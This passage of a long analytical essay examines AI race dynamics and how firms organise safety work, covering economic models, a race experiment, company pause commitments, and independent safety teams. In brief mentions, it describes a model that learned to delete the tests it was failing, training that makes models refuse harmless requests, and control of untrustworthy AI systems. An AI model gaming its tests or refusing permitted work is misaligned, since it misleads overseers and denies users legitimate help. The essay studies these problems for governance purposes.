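In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer when it arrives, because each firm can spend on both speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A limit on chips could therefore make a race among many firms safer but a race between two firms more dangerous. In the model, mergers or a cautious government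 project can also help in some circumstances.

The model assumes that speed and safety share a single budget, so every unit spent on speed is a unit not spent on safety. It shows how rivalry affects firms that face this trade-off, but it cannot be evidence that firms face it.

### Why other models give different answers

A year earlier, one of the three economists had reached almost the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) presents a model in which players are most reckless when there are two of them and become less reckless as more join. Each player decides how tightly to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that hits every player.

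In this model, the risk depends only on the least restricted technology. A player who is more careful than the most reckless one therefore reduces their own chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of restriction, and the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels can last.

The arithmetic of the simple contest can explain both results. Speeding up by 10 percent raises a firm's chance of winning by 2.4 percentage points with one rival but only 0.9 points with nine. In Polborn's model, loosening restrictions adds the same danger whether or not the firm wins, so a firm with many rivals takes on that danger for a smaller gain. In a race that ends with the first AGI, a firm's carelessness does harm only if the firm wins. With more rivals, the danger it adds shrinks along with its chance of winning, so its incentive to speed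 up depends on the proportional increase in that chance, which is 5 percent with one rival and 9 percent with nine.

Which model fits better depends on the danger. Any widely available system that helps people make biological weapons is dangerous, even if its developer is last in the race. If the main danger is that the first very powerful system escapes control, the leader's safety matters most. By Polborn's formula, two rivals are worse than three only if the most reckless player values victory less than it fears the catastrophe.

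*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* examines how the price of compute, rather than the number of firms, affects safety. The effect depends on θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them, and every developer doubles both kinds of spending. The odds of avoiding a disaster then rise by 19 percent if θ is 0.5 but fall by 16 percent if θ is 1.5. Making compute more expensive would therefore reduce safety in the first case and increase it in the second.

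In the same model, a small subsidy to a careful developer can increase the danger of disaster, because the developer spends part of it on performance, which makes safety harder to achieve. A very large subsidy to one developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the developer can focus on safety. Subsidies usually help when the developer is much more careful than its competitors, but often make the outcome worse when it is only somewhat more careful.

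Gan tries to measure what makes companies race. He asks how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a company accepts it. Three companies under a common rule, which sets one research share for all of them to maximise their joint profit, would accept a month's delay that cut the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A racing company demands a cut of about 8.3 points:

| Reason for demanding a larger cut | Points |
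|---|---|
| The company prefers earlier profits | 0.25 |
| It counts only a third of the danger its speed adds | 0.5 |
| Arriving earlier improves its chance of the commercial prize | 7.5 |

Under the common rule, the scenario's 18 months lengthen to 69 and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 6 percent. Removing the commercial contest would close 91 percent of that gap. If the companies already counted all the danger they caused, removing the contest would close only another 39 percent, so the contest and the companies' failure to count all that danger make each other's effects worse. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the shares of the gap closed fall from 91 and 39 percent to 69 and 20 percent.

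The contest plays a large role in Gan's results partly because of his method. He assumes that racing companies put half their compute into capability research, and he makes the contest strong enough to produce that share. His figures show that impatience and shared danger alone could not explain such a fast race, but they do not measure how strong the real contest is.

Gan also finds that more companies make the race faster, even though they don't share a fixed pool of compute. In the model, two companies put 11 percent of their compute into capability research, three put in 50 percent and four put in 95 percent. Publishing all capability findings immediately would slow them to the coordinated pace, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, publication is delayed and would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

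A guaranteed share of compute protects safety research without limiting capability research. In his model, if a regulator made all three companies raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute, they would put all of the remaining 75 percent into capability research, leaving none for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limited their speed. The model exaggerates the companies' response because they earn nothing from customers and lose nothing by cutting them off. A real company could not cut off its customers for long, but it could take some compute from them to keep up its speed.

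### When danger restrains rivals

A race is most dangerous if losing narrowly is as bad as losing by a wide margin. If the fastest developer always wins, a tiny increase in speed can turn certain defeat into victory, and it always pays to cut a little more safety. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, replaces this cliff with a gradual change in the chance of winning. A developer should then move money from safety to capability only if

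(relative fall in its chance of being safe) / (relative rise in its chance of winning) < relative loss if the rival wins

Suppose moving some money from safety to capability would raise a developer's chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent, a relative rise of 10 percent, and lower its chance of building a safe system from 80 to 76 percent, a relative fall of 5 percent. The fall is half the rise, so the developer should move the money only if a win by its rival would be worth less than half as much to it as its own win. Suppose it values a safe victory by the rival at 70 percent of its own. If the rival is equally likely to build a safe system, the loss from the rival winning is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and the developer should leave the money in safety. If the rival is only half as likely to do so, the loss is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the developer should move it. Two developers who both want a safe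 outcome can therefore race because each thinks the other is careless.

One reader of the essay doubted that a single final victory is the main incentive. The reader argued that, in practice, every gain in capability brings a company more money and power for the next round, which creates pressure to compete even if nobody expects to win outright.

*Against racing to AGI* rejects the common description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. One of its reasons is that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show that when risk is low, each of two firms wants to continue whatever its rival does, but when risk is high, each wants to stop if the other stops. The firms then need to coordinate, but neither has to act against its own interest.

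Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that fits the second case. When an interviewer asked Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

In one model of two rival firms, both may race forever if news of a rival's decision to stop travels too slowly, or if each thinks the other is probably irrational and will never stop. Better monitoring usually helps, but it can also tempt each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop. At intermediate levels of trust, this temptation can break an agreement that would have held with slower monitoring.

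In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can slow down, pause and resume development. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and both firms risk a disaster whenever the more advanced one is above it. The firms race when the risk is low and keep to a safe pace, without government enforcement, when it is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome can last.

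In the model, both firms are better off slowing down together only if the risk of disaster is high. Suppose their profits would grow by 20 percent a year if both raced, and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. Keeping pace with safety would then give them 10 percent growth and no risk. If the risk above the threshold is constant, racing together is better for both unless the chance of disaster is more than about 10 percent a year. The firms count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about the people a disaster would kill, they would slow down at a lower risk.

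In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress favours restraint, whereas in Trager's it can encourage recklessness. Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold rises by itself, at no cost to the firms, so faster progress shortens the time a careful firm must wait. Their firms also watch each other and respond. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms choose only once, so none can reward a rival for slowing down. Restraint is therefore more plausible if companies can see what their rivals are doing. Keeping new capabilities secret until release makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival reacts.

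### An experiment with a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Its 338 participants, recruited online, played against each other in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half.

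Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more points immediately. Against a rival who chose Safe, Unsafe earned 2.4 points and Safe earned 1. Against a rival who chose Unsafe, Unsafe earned 2 points and Safe earned 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and about nine on average, but players did not know when it would end. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

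A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the game. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, and this was the only difference between the groups. A player's actual chance was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. The rules imply the following average earnings for a nine-round game.

| One player's choices | Rival's choices | Maximum 10% | Maximum 60% | Maximum 90% |
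|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

The results supported neither of Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. One possible reason for the first result is that a single Unsafe round was enough to beat a Safe rival and was worth about 100 points in both groups.

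The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people responded to their rival's last move. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a participant's odds of doing the same were about 1.9 times as high (p = 0.001). Someone who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65 percent of the time.

The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent (p = 0.048). When the analysis left out first-round choices, the reduction was 21 percent and could easily have been chance (p = 0.113). For participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates suggest a slight opposite effect, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

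The experiment is reasonable evidence that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, even when they may lose their earnings. It is weaker evidence that the rival's behaviour causes this response, because the rivals' moves were not randomly assigned. It also cannot measure how much danger rivalry adds, because every participant had a rival. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the game did not test whether fear of a shared catastrophe restrains people. The results may also not apply to AI developers, because the participants played online for points and had no board, safety staff or regulator to answer to.

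### What companies promise to do if rivals do not

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. It removed that promise in February 2026. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, chief science officer Jared Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

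Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the new approach of separating what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate AI research, for example, the policy recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even the most capable governments could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. Anthropic itself plans to pay for ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical development work and publish reports on the risks. It has also promised to follow the industry recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

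The newsletter Memorandum reports that Anthropic would now consider a pause only if it led the field and the risk of catastrophe was material. In June 2026 the company published a report in favour of a coordinated slowdown. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. A summary from Fudan University gives the company's reason, which is that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a coordinated one.

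In September, Amodei publicly called for "pacing the frontier", and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. By Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's share filing, the company will act alone on only one part of this, accepting outside evaluators working inside it. The voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House on 29 September covers safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of AI development.

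Anthropic's basic reason for staying at the frontier, which predates all of these documents, is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes this argument from the company's constitution for Claude. The argument is an example of the careless-rival case in the LessWrong essay's inequality, and it depends on the judgment that rivals really are more careless.

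Gan's model partly supports the company's argument. If one of three equal companies almost stops capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is only about a quarter of the improvement that a common rule would bring. But an 18-point reduction is large, and it contradicts the stronger claim that a lone pause could make the world less safe. That claim holds only if the company that pauses is much more careful than its rivals, or loses the ability to do valuable safety research or influence others.

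Critics object that a promise to pause matters only when a company has a lot to lose by keeping it. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made its promise and $380 billion in the month it withdrew the promise. Tech Trenches calls the original promise a brake, and criticises Anthropic for replacing the one line that could have prevented a release with one that documents it. The State of AI quotes a more sympathetic departing employee, Coxon, who called Anthropic's safety work sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving.

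The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues gives the critics some support, since a firm that credibly commits to going slowly can persuade its rivals to slow down. But Anthropic could delete its promise by publishing a new version of its own policy, so rivals may never have had much reason to rely on it. A promise set in law or in a contract with outsiders would be harder to withdraw.

Other companies have said their safeguards may depend on what their rivals do. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change, check that it did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols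 might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

These clauses apply the logic of Polborn's model, in which the most reckless developer sets the risk for everyone. If criminals can already get instructions for a weapon from a rival's system, a company that refuses to give them loses customers and prevents little harm. The argument is fairly good for that kind of misuse, provided the rival's system is as capable and as easy to get. It does not work for dangers that arise inside the company, because a company that stops monitoring its own AI agents when a rival does so adds a second set of unmonitored agents.

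## What decoupling by organisational design means

A company that writes its own safety policy can weaken it when a rival pulls ahead. Supporters of organisational decoupling want to make this harder by taking some decisions away from the people responsible for capability. A designer can separate four things: the safety budget, the authority to stop a release, the company's legal purpose and ownership, and the organisation that does the safety work.

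| What the designer separates | Example | How capability managers could still get their way |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $100 million a year that no other department can touch | They ignore what the researchers find |
| Authority | A safety officer who must sign every release | They replace the officer, or tell the officer too little |
| Purpose and ownership | A charter that ranks public safety above profit | Nobody with the power to enforce the charter does so |
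| Organisation | A licensed outside body that tests models | They pick the most lenient body, or limit what it sees |

A company can separate any of these without the others, but each is weaker alone. A team with $100 million and no authority can write an excellent report on a model but can't stop the company from releasing it. An officer who can stop any release but employs no researchers will rarely know when to use that power.

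*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes placing a team inside each leading AI company, with an employee's access, independent funding and the power to halt a defined set of actions. The proposal copies bank supervision, which the paper says works for three reasons: the bank does not pay the supervisor, the supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and the supervisor can act, for instance by freezing a product or blocking a dividend. An evaluator who can only work inside the company and publish findings has none of these advantages.

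Some bank supervisors, including the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, are funded by fees from banks. The fees are compulsory, so a bank that dislikes a decision cannot stop paying. A government could charge AI companies for their safety teams in the same way, as long as the companies did not set the amount.

A legal purpose changes what a company's leaders must aim for, but doesn't give anyone else the power to stop them. A charter that ranks safety above profit gives the board grounds to refuse a profitable release. But the charter achieves little if the only people who can sue over a breach or replace the board are shareholders who want the profit.

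*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) discusses moving the assessment out of the company to licensed expert bodies, which would judge whether an AI system meets safety criteria. The main risk it discusses is regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the body that oversees them. For example, if developers could choose among several licensed bodies, the strictest might get no customers.

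An outside body also tends to know less about the company. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers this problem for auditors who check whether a company's risk controls work. It favours having a chief auditor on the company's staff who brings in outsiders and gives them different levels of access to sensitive information.

### Ceremonial decoupling

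Sociologists use "decoupling" in almost the opposite sense, to describe a formal structure that exists on paper but does not govern what the organisation does. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations create many departments and procedures because the law, the professions and public opinion expect them. When people began to worry about safety and pollution, organisations added programmes for both. These programmes bring an organisation trust and money whether or not they work.

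The programme may then get in the way of the organisation's other work. Dropping it would lose the trust, and enforcing it strictly would produce a public record of every failure. Meyer and Rowan described an easier option, keeping the programme but not looking closely at its results. Goals become vague, so that hospitals, in their example, aim to treat patients rather than cure them. Inspections become formalities, and performance data disappear. Nobody has to be dishonest, because staff and outsiders assume that everyone else is acting in good faith.

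A separate safety division can decay in the same way. Suppose a company creates one after an accident, and investors and newspapers praise the decision. A year later, the division objects to a launch that would bring in a quarter of the year's revenue. Managers would lose that revenue if they obeyed the division, and the good publicity if they openly overruled it. It is easier for them to send the division the next model only a week before launch, ask for "input" rather than a decision, and keep no record of how often they take its advice. The division keeps its budget, staff and name. Separation makes this easier because the engineers who build the model may never learn what the division found.

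Meyer and Rowan expected ceremony mainly where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car more easily than a school leaver's education. AI safety is more like education, because a model that causes no disaster for a year may have been safe or lucky.

There is some evidence of ceremony in AI companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners' work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. A few covered finance, human resources and healthcare, where laws already apply. Companies there often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it.

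In the other direction, the review found that earlier studies described work that depended on individual enthusiasts, while studies since 2023 describe dedicated jobs, established tests and, in some companies, documentation that counts towards staff performance targets. Most of this evidence is what practitioners told researchers. Of the studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the review cannot establish whether the new jobs made any system less harmful.

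*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that growing regulatory pressure leads companies to add visible committees and roles without a matching gain in control over what they deploy. This prediction still needs testing. Employees can also work to narrow the gap between a company's formal structures and its practice. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) argues that individuals with enough discretion can use their company's announced values to change what it actually does.

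To tell a working safety division from a ceremonial one, an outsider needs to know how often it objected to a release and how often its objections changed the release. A division that objects ten times a year and changes nothing is ceremonial, but one that never objects may have had nothing to object to.

### The argument for an independent safety team

The full case for separation starts from who controls what in a company. The production team controls the technical work, while the owners control goals, hiring and pay. The public bears much of the risk but controls almost nothing. A safety team could represent the public, but the owners can ignore its advice, fire members they find troublesome or hire only agreeable ones. They have a reason to do all three because safety sometimes costs money, and they may lose out to competitors that do these things if they refrain.

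The team therefore needs protection at each of these points. Its money could come from the state, from a legally fixed share of the production budget, or from public donations that the company must match. The team should hire and fire its own staff, and have the legal power to compel the company to act when lives are at risk. It should also belong to a federation of safety teams from many companies, which could support it in a dispute with a rich employer. Whistleblowers would need legal protection, and the federation might offer them their next job.

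In this plan, the team still works inside the company, because often only people who work on an AI system every day know it well enough to judge it. Outside inspectors can certify a restaurant kitchen with a standard checklist because people understand its hazards, but people do not yet understand the hazards of AI well enough for that.

This argument does not show that the two teams' goals diverge beyond repair, because its premise is only that safety is uncorrelated with what helps production. Suppose the production team makes 100 decisions that all help the product, and each either improves or reduces safety. If there is no correlation, about 50 of them improve safety, so the two teams agree about half the time. Directly opposed goals would require a strong negative correlation. To show that the divergence is irreparable, the argument would also have to show that no law or invention could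 reduce it. For example, making companies liable for accidents would make some unsafe decisions unprofitable.

A safety team makes a difference only if it can sometimes overrule the production team. That is enough to support making it independent. If the production team always gets its way on 100 decisions, of which the safety team likes 50 and dislikes 50, all 100 go ahead, just as they would without a safety team. If the safety team could block the ten most dangerous, it would make a difference. The power to block would also matter if the two goals nearly always agreed and only five decisions reduced safety, because one of those five could be catastrophic.

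The plan gives less attention to who controls the safety team. A team that picks its own members, cannot lose its funding and loses nothing from delay has little reason to approve a release that is probably safe. The company would need a way to appeal the team's decisions, such as to a court or a regulator.

### Paying for what is easy to measure

A company can neglect safety even if nobody there wants to. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would then spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

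An hour spent on one task is not available for another. If the tasks are equally tiring, a worker will do both only if an extra hour earns the same on each. When an employer cannot measure one task, an extra hour on it earns the worker nothing. To get both done, the employer must then pay nothing extra for the measured task either, which means paying a fixed salary.

In an AI company, capability is the easier task to measure. Test scores and revenue arrive within weeks, whereas much of safety consists of accidents that do not happen. Suppose a company has two managers who will each work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and divide the time as the company asks. After that, work becomes steadily more unpleasant, and hour *t* has a personal cost of 5(*t* − 40) dollars. The company offers a bonus of $50 for each hour of capability progress. A manager who accepts works until the cost of another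 hour equals the bonus:

5(*t* − 40) = 50, so *t* = 50

All 50 hours go to capability, because an hour of safety work earns no bonus.

| Arrangement | Capability hours | Safety hours |
|---|---|---|
| Both managers do both tasks for fixed salaries | 40 | 40 |
| Both managers do both tasks, with the capability bonus | 100 | 0 |
| One manager does each task, and only the capability manager can earn the bonus | 50 | 40 |

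If both managers do both tasks, the company must choose between fixed salaries, under which they balance the two tasks but work unhurriedly, and bonuses, under which they stop doing safety work. If each manager does only one task, the company can pay the capability manager a bonus, because she has no safety work to neglect, and pay the safety manager a fixed salary. Compared with paying both managers fixed salaries, the company gains ten hours of capability work and loses no safety work.

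Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a more general version. Even if two workers are equally good at everything, the employer should give one the tasks that are easy to measure and the other the rest. The first worker should have stronger bonus incentives and more work, and only one person should be responsible for each task.

Ownership affects effort in a similar way. At the time of their article, people who owned a franchised fast-food restaurant kept at least 90 percent of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of chain-owned restaurants typically earned no bonus. A franchisee who lets the restaurant decline loses part of its value, but a salaried manager does not, so a large bonus could tempt the manager to let it decline. Shares in an AI company work as a bonus for anything that raises the share price. A safety manager with a fixed salary and a large shareholding therefore still has a reason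 to want the launch, even if safety and capability work have separate job descriptions.

Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to separate tasks. A factory worker on piece rates may always be able to work faster by taking less care. Similarly, the manager who trains an AI model chooses its data and the behaviour that training rewards. If the model's safety depends mostly on these choices, the safety manager may spend all 40 hours repairing damage done during the training manager's 50 hours.

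The result also changes if work on one task makes the other easier. A bonus for capability work would then encourage safety work as well, and the company would have less reason to split the jobs. Some spillovers between safety and capability research may have this effect.

A company could instead try to measure safety and pay people for improving it. But people would then work on whatever the company measured. For example, training a model on short refusals raises its safety score but can also make it refuse harmless requests.

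### Separate advocates for release and delay

In *Advocates* (1999), the economists Dewatripont and Tirole gave another reason for separate teams. As *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains their argument, an organisation can verify which decision it made more easily than the information behind it, so it ties an investigator's reward to the decision. A single investigator then has little reason to look for evidence on both sides, because conflicting findings cancel out.

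Suppose a company plans a limited release of a new model. Evidence of large benefits would move it to a full release, evidence of serious danger would move it to no release, and both together would leave the plan unchanged. Each search has a 50 percent chance of finding something. An investigator earns a reward if the plan changes. If she looks only for benefits, it changes with probability 0.5. If she also looks for dangers, it changes only when exactly one search succeeds:

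0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

The second search doubles her work and adds nothing to her expected reward, however large the reward is.

Now suppose the company hires two advocates and rewards one for a full release and the other for no release. Each wins only by finding evidence when the other finds none, which has a probability of 0.25. If a search costs an advocate $20,000 worth of effort, a reward of $80,000 is enough to make it worthwhile. The company pays $40,000 on average and gets both searches.

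This supports having a safety team that looks only for danger and a product team that argues for release. Only the person who decides between them has to be neutral. A chief executive who answers to investors for revenue is not neutral, so advocacy probably works less well inside a company than in a court.

Beniers and colleagues assume that advocates cannot hide evidence. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) drop that assumption. They find that an adviser who disagrees more with the decision-maker has more reason to investigate but reveals less of what she learns. A safety team might leave out reassuring results, and a product team might leave out worrying ones.

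Advocacy can also take time. If both teams search for evidence over several months and the product team finds strong evidence early, the safety team can no longer win a complete halt. It may then stop looking unless the company also rewards it for limiting the release. Beniers and colleagues show that the company can pay less in rewards if one team searches first and the other responds, but the decision then takes longer or rests on less evidence. For a developer with a short lead over its rivals, the delay may cost more than the rewards.

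### The case for integration

The opposing view is that the people who build a system have to make it safe. If a finished model is unsafe, a separate team can add a filter or refuse to approve it, but the engineers who chose the training data could have avoided the problem. Shah and colleagues advise developers to start from designs that are easy to keep safe, which only the designers can do.

Studies of practitioners give this view some support. According to a review by Deng and colleagues, teams in earlier studies often neglected fairness when they first planned a feature and reacted only after outsiders reported bias. In studies from 2024 and 2025, many teams looked for bias in their data and considered who might be harmed at that stage. Deng and colleagues recommend building such work into everyday routines rather than adding separate tools and compliance documents.

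Integration also depends on what a company rewards. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, reports that people who push for ethical practices often meet inertia and unclear mandates if ethics is not part of performance metrics. *Organization Matters* (2025) similarly finds that the effectiveness of red teamers, who attack AI systems to find their faults, depends on resources, the division of tasks and competing priorities. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) suggests, based on observations of one large organisation, that a company with many business units may not need a central review board.

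The strongest argument for integrating safety staff with engineers is that a company loses knowledge when it separates them. An engineer may remember that a model learned to delete the tests it was failing, while a safety researcher in another building sees only the model's final scores. Giving the safety team the power to block a launch can leave it with even less information, because the engineer then has a reason not to mention the deleted tests.

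But integration brings back the problem of the manager with two tasks. An engineer with a capability bonus and a general duty to be careful will tend to work for the bonus. Adding safety to the performance targets helps only with the measurable parts of safety.

Researchers can test such arrangements more easily on AI agents than on people. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), one agent manages eight coding agents as they build a classifier together. A high safety score necessarily means a lower business score. Some versions of the experiment add a safety review or change who is responsible for safety, and one combines a written safety target with a safety lead who has the power to enforce it. For comparison, the researchers also tell a single agent that it is responsible for safety, because a new structure might help only by prompting agents to care about safety. Similarly, a company that creates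 a safety division usually also announces that safety matters, and the announcement alone might change how people work.

The arguments for integration and separation are mostly about different jobs. Engineers have to do much of the work of making a model safe, because their choices determine how safe it is. They are badly placed to judge whether it is safe enough to release, because their pay and reputation depend on the answer. A company can make safety part of the engineers' design work and have a separate group judge the result, but some people in that group must understand training well enough to ask about deleted tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most developers had documented no independent oversight of their safety decisions.

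### Better methods and greater willingness to pay

The safety-usefulness model from Redwood Research distinguishes two ways of making an AI system safer. A developer can use better methods, which provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or it can increase its "safety budget", the loss of usefulness it accepts. Because this budget is measured in usefulness rather than money, a company can give its safety division $100 million and still have a safety budget close to zero if it never delays or restricts anything.

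Suppose a developer can choose among three measures, with invented figures.

| Measure | Risk removed | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 30 points | 3% |
| Outside testing | 20 points | 5% |
| Delayed release | 25 points | 8% |

A developer willing to lose 8 percent of usefulness will choose monitoring and outside testing, which together remove 50 points of risk. If it accepts a loss of 16 percent, it can add the delay and remove 75 points. If research halves the usefulness lost to each measure, the developer can remove the same 75 points while losing 8 percent. Separate research funding can help produce those better methods. Someone with the authority to stop a release can force the developer to accept a larger loss of usefulness.

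The model fits a developer that takes the risks seriously but is in a hurry. For such a developer, capability research can increase safety, because a longer lead over competitors lets it give up more usefulness for the sake of safety. Redwood Research thinks this effect is weaker than it first appears, since advances spread quickly between companies.

If a developer already weighs the risk from its own systems correctly against the risk from other people, pressing it to give up more usefulness for safety could do harm. Suppose its systems help prevent catastrophes that other people would cause. A further restriction that lowered the risk from its own systems by one point but raised the risk from others by two would make the world less safe. To reduce the total risk, this developer needs better methods rather than more restrictions.

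Other developers care less about the risks and act on them only under pressure. The model still works if the pressure comes from well-informed employees, who might threaten to quit. They can ask for the measures that remove the most risk relative to the usefulness lost, and see whether the company complies.

The model fails when the developer chooses measures to satisfy people with different beliefs. For instance, it may prefer outside testing to monitoring because the public can see the testing. Laws have a related problem, because legislators must choose measures in advance and prefer those that inspectors can check. A legal limit on total risk would in theory lead the developer to choose the cheapest effective measures, but Redwood Research thinks such a limit is implausible and expects the risk assessments behind it to be inaccurate.

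This kind of pressure can lead to what Redwood Research calls "safety theater", which closely resembles ceremonial decoupling. Redwood therefore favours techniques that work even if the company using them is not very sincere. It also thinks outsiders can check the control of untrustworthy AI systems more reliably than they can check alignment.

Based on the model, a company could also give a safety team the power to delay releases but limit the total delay, for example to 40 days a year, which the team could use on whichever models it chose. The team would then have a reason to save the days for the most dangerous models. The weakness is that 40 days would not be enough in a year when a model needed 60.

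### Who decides and who bears the cost

The main objection to decoupling is that a protected budget changes who decides but does not remove the trade-off. In the example of the two managers, the company got 100 hours of capability work when it paid both of them a capability bonus, but only 50 after it split their jobs. It could hire a third manager to make up the difference, but it could have done that without splitting the jobs.

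The best reply is that the drawback is real, but its size depends on where the company starts. A company that paid both managers a fixed salary, for fear that they would neglect safety, gains ten hours of capability work from the split. A company that was neglecting safety to maximise capability has to give up some capability. Decoupling can therefore increase both safety and capability in a badly organised company, but not in one already on the frontier between the two.

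Changing who approves proposals can also change how much work people put into them. Gerardi, Monzon and Grillo, in *The Perils of Friendly Oversight*, model a politician who proposes a reform and an authority that must approve it. A sympathetic authority can make approval less likely, because the politician does less to improve the proposal. This happens when the politician is easy to motivate and the existing situation is not too attractive. Similarly, a product team that expects a strict safety review might fix a model's faults before submitting it, so the release might need little delay. A reviewer who was certain to refuse would not have this effect, since the team would gain nothing by improving the model.

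The cost may be justified even where all of it remains. In the earlier example of a release with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, an independent body that blocked the release would cost the company 5 and save the public 450.

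## Safety and output in other hazardous industries

Mines, factories and power stations have had safety departments and government inspectors for generations. Economists can use their records to test whether safety reduces output, and investigators have studied in detail how some of these organisations failed.

### How cost pressure wears down safety

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as movement within a space that has three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, staff have more work than they will accept if it crosses the second, and the work becomes unsafe if it crosses the third. Managers move away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and staff move away from overwork by finding easier ways to do the job. Both movements tend to lead toward the safety boundary. This can happen without anyone choosing danger, because people vary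 their methods a little from day to day and the variations that save money or effort tend to last.

Backup defences can hide this drift. Suppose a plant has three independent defences that each fail 1 percent of the time. All three will fail together once in a million occasions. If each one declines under cost pressure until it fails 10 percent of the time, that rises to once in a thousand. Staff still see nothing wrong on an ordinary day because at least one defence works.

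In 1987 a ferry capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traces the accident to separate decisions about the ship's equipment, cargo, passenger numbers, docking procedure and timetable. The people who made these decisions were each trying to be efficient in their own department, and none could see the combined risk.

This account supports the view that safety and output compete, but Rasmussen's preferred remedy could improve both. He doubts that wider safety margins help much, because people tend to use them up. AI developers in a race may do the same with the margin gained from a safety breakthrough. He prefers to show people where the limits of safe operation are and let them practise working near them. A company that knows these limits can work closer to them without an accident. But his evidence comes mainly from accidents, so it doesn't show how many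 companies under the same pressure avoided them.

### When money is short

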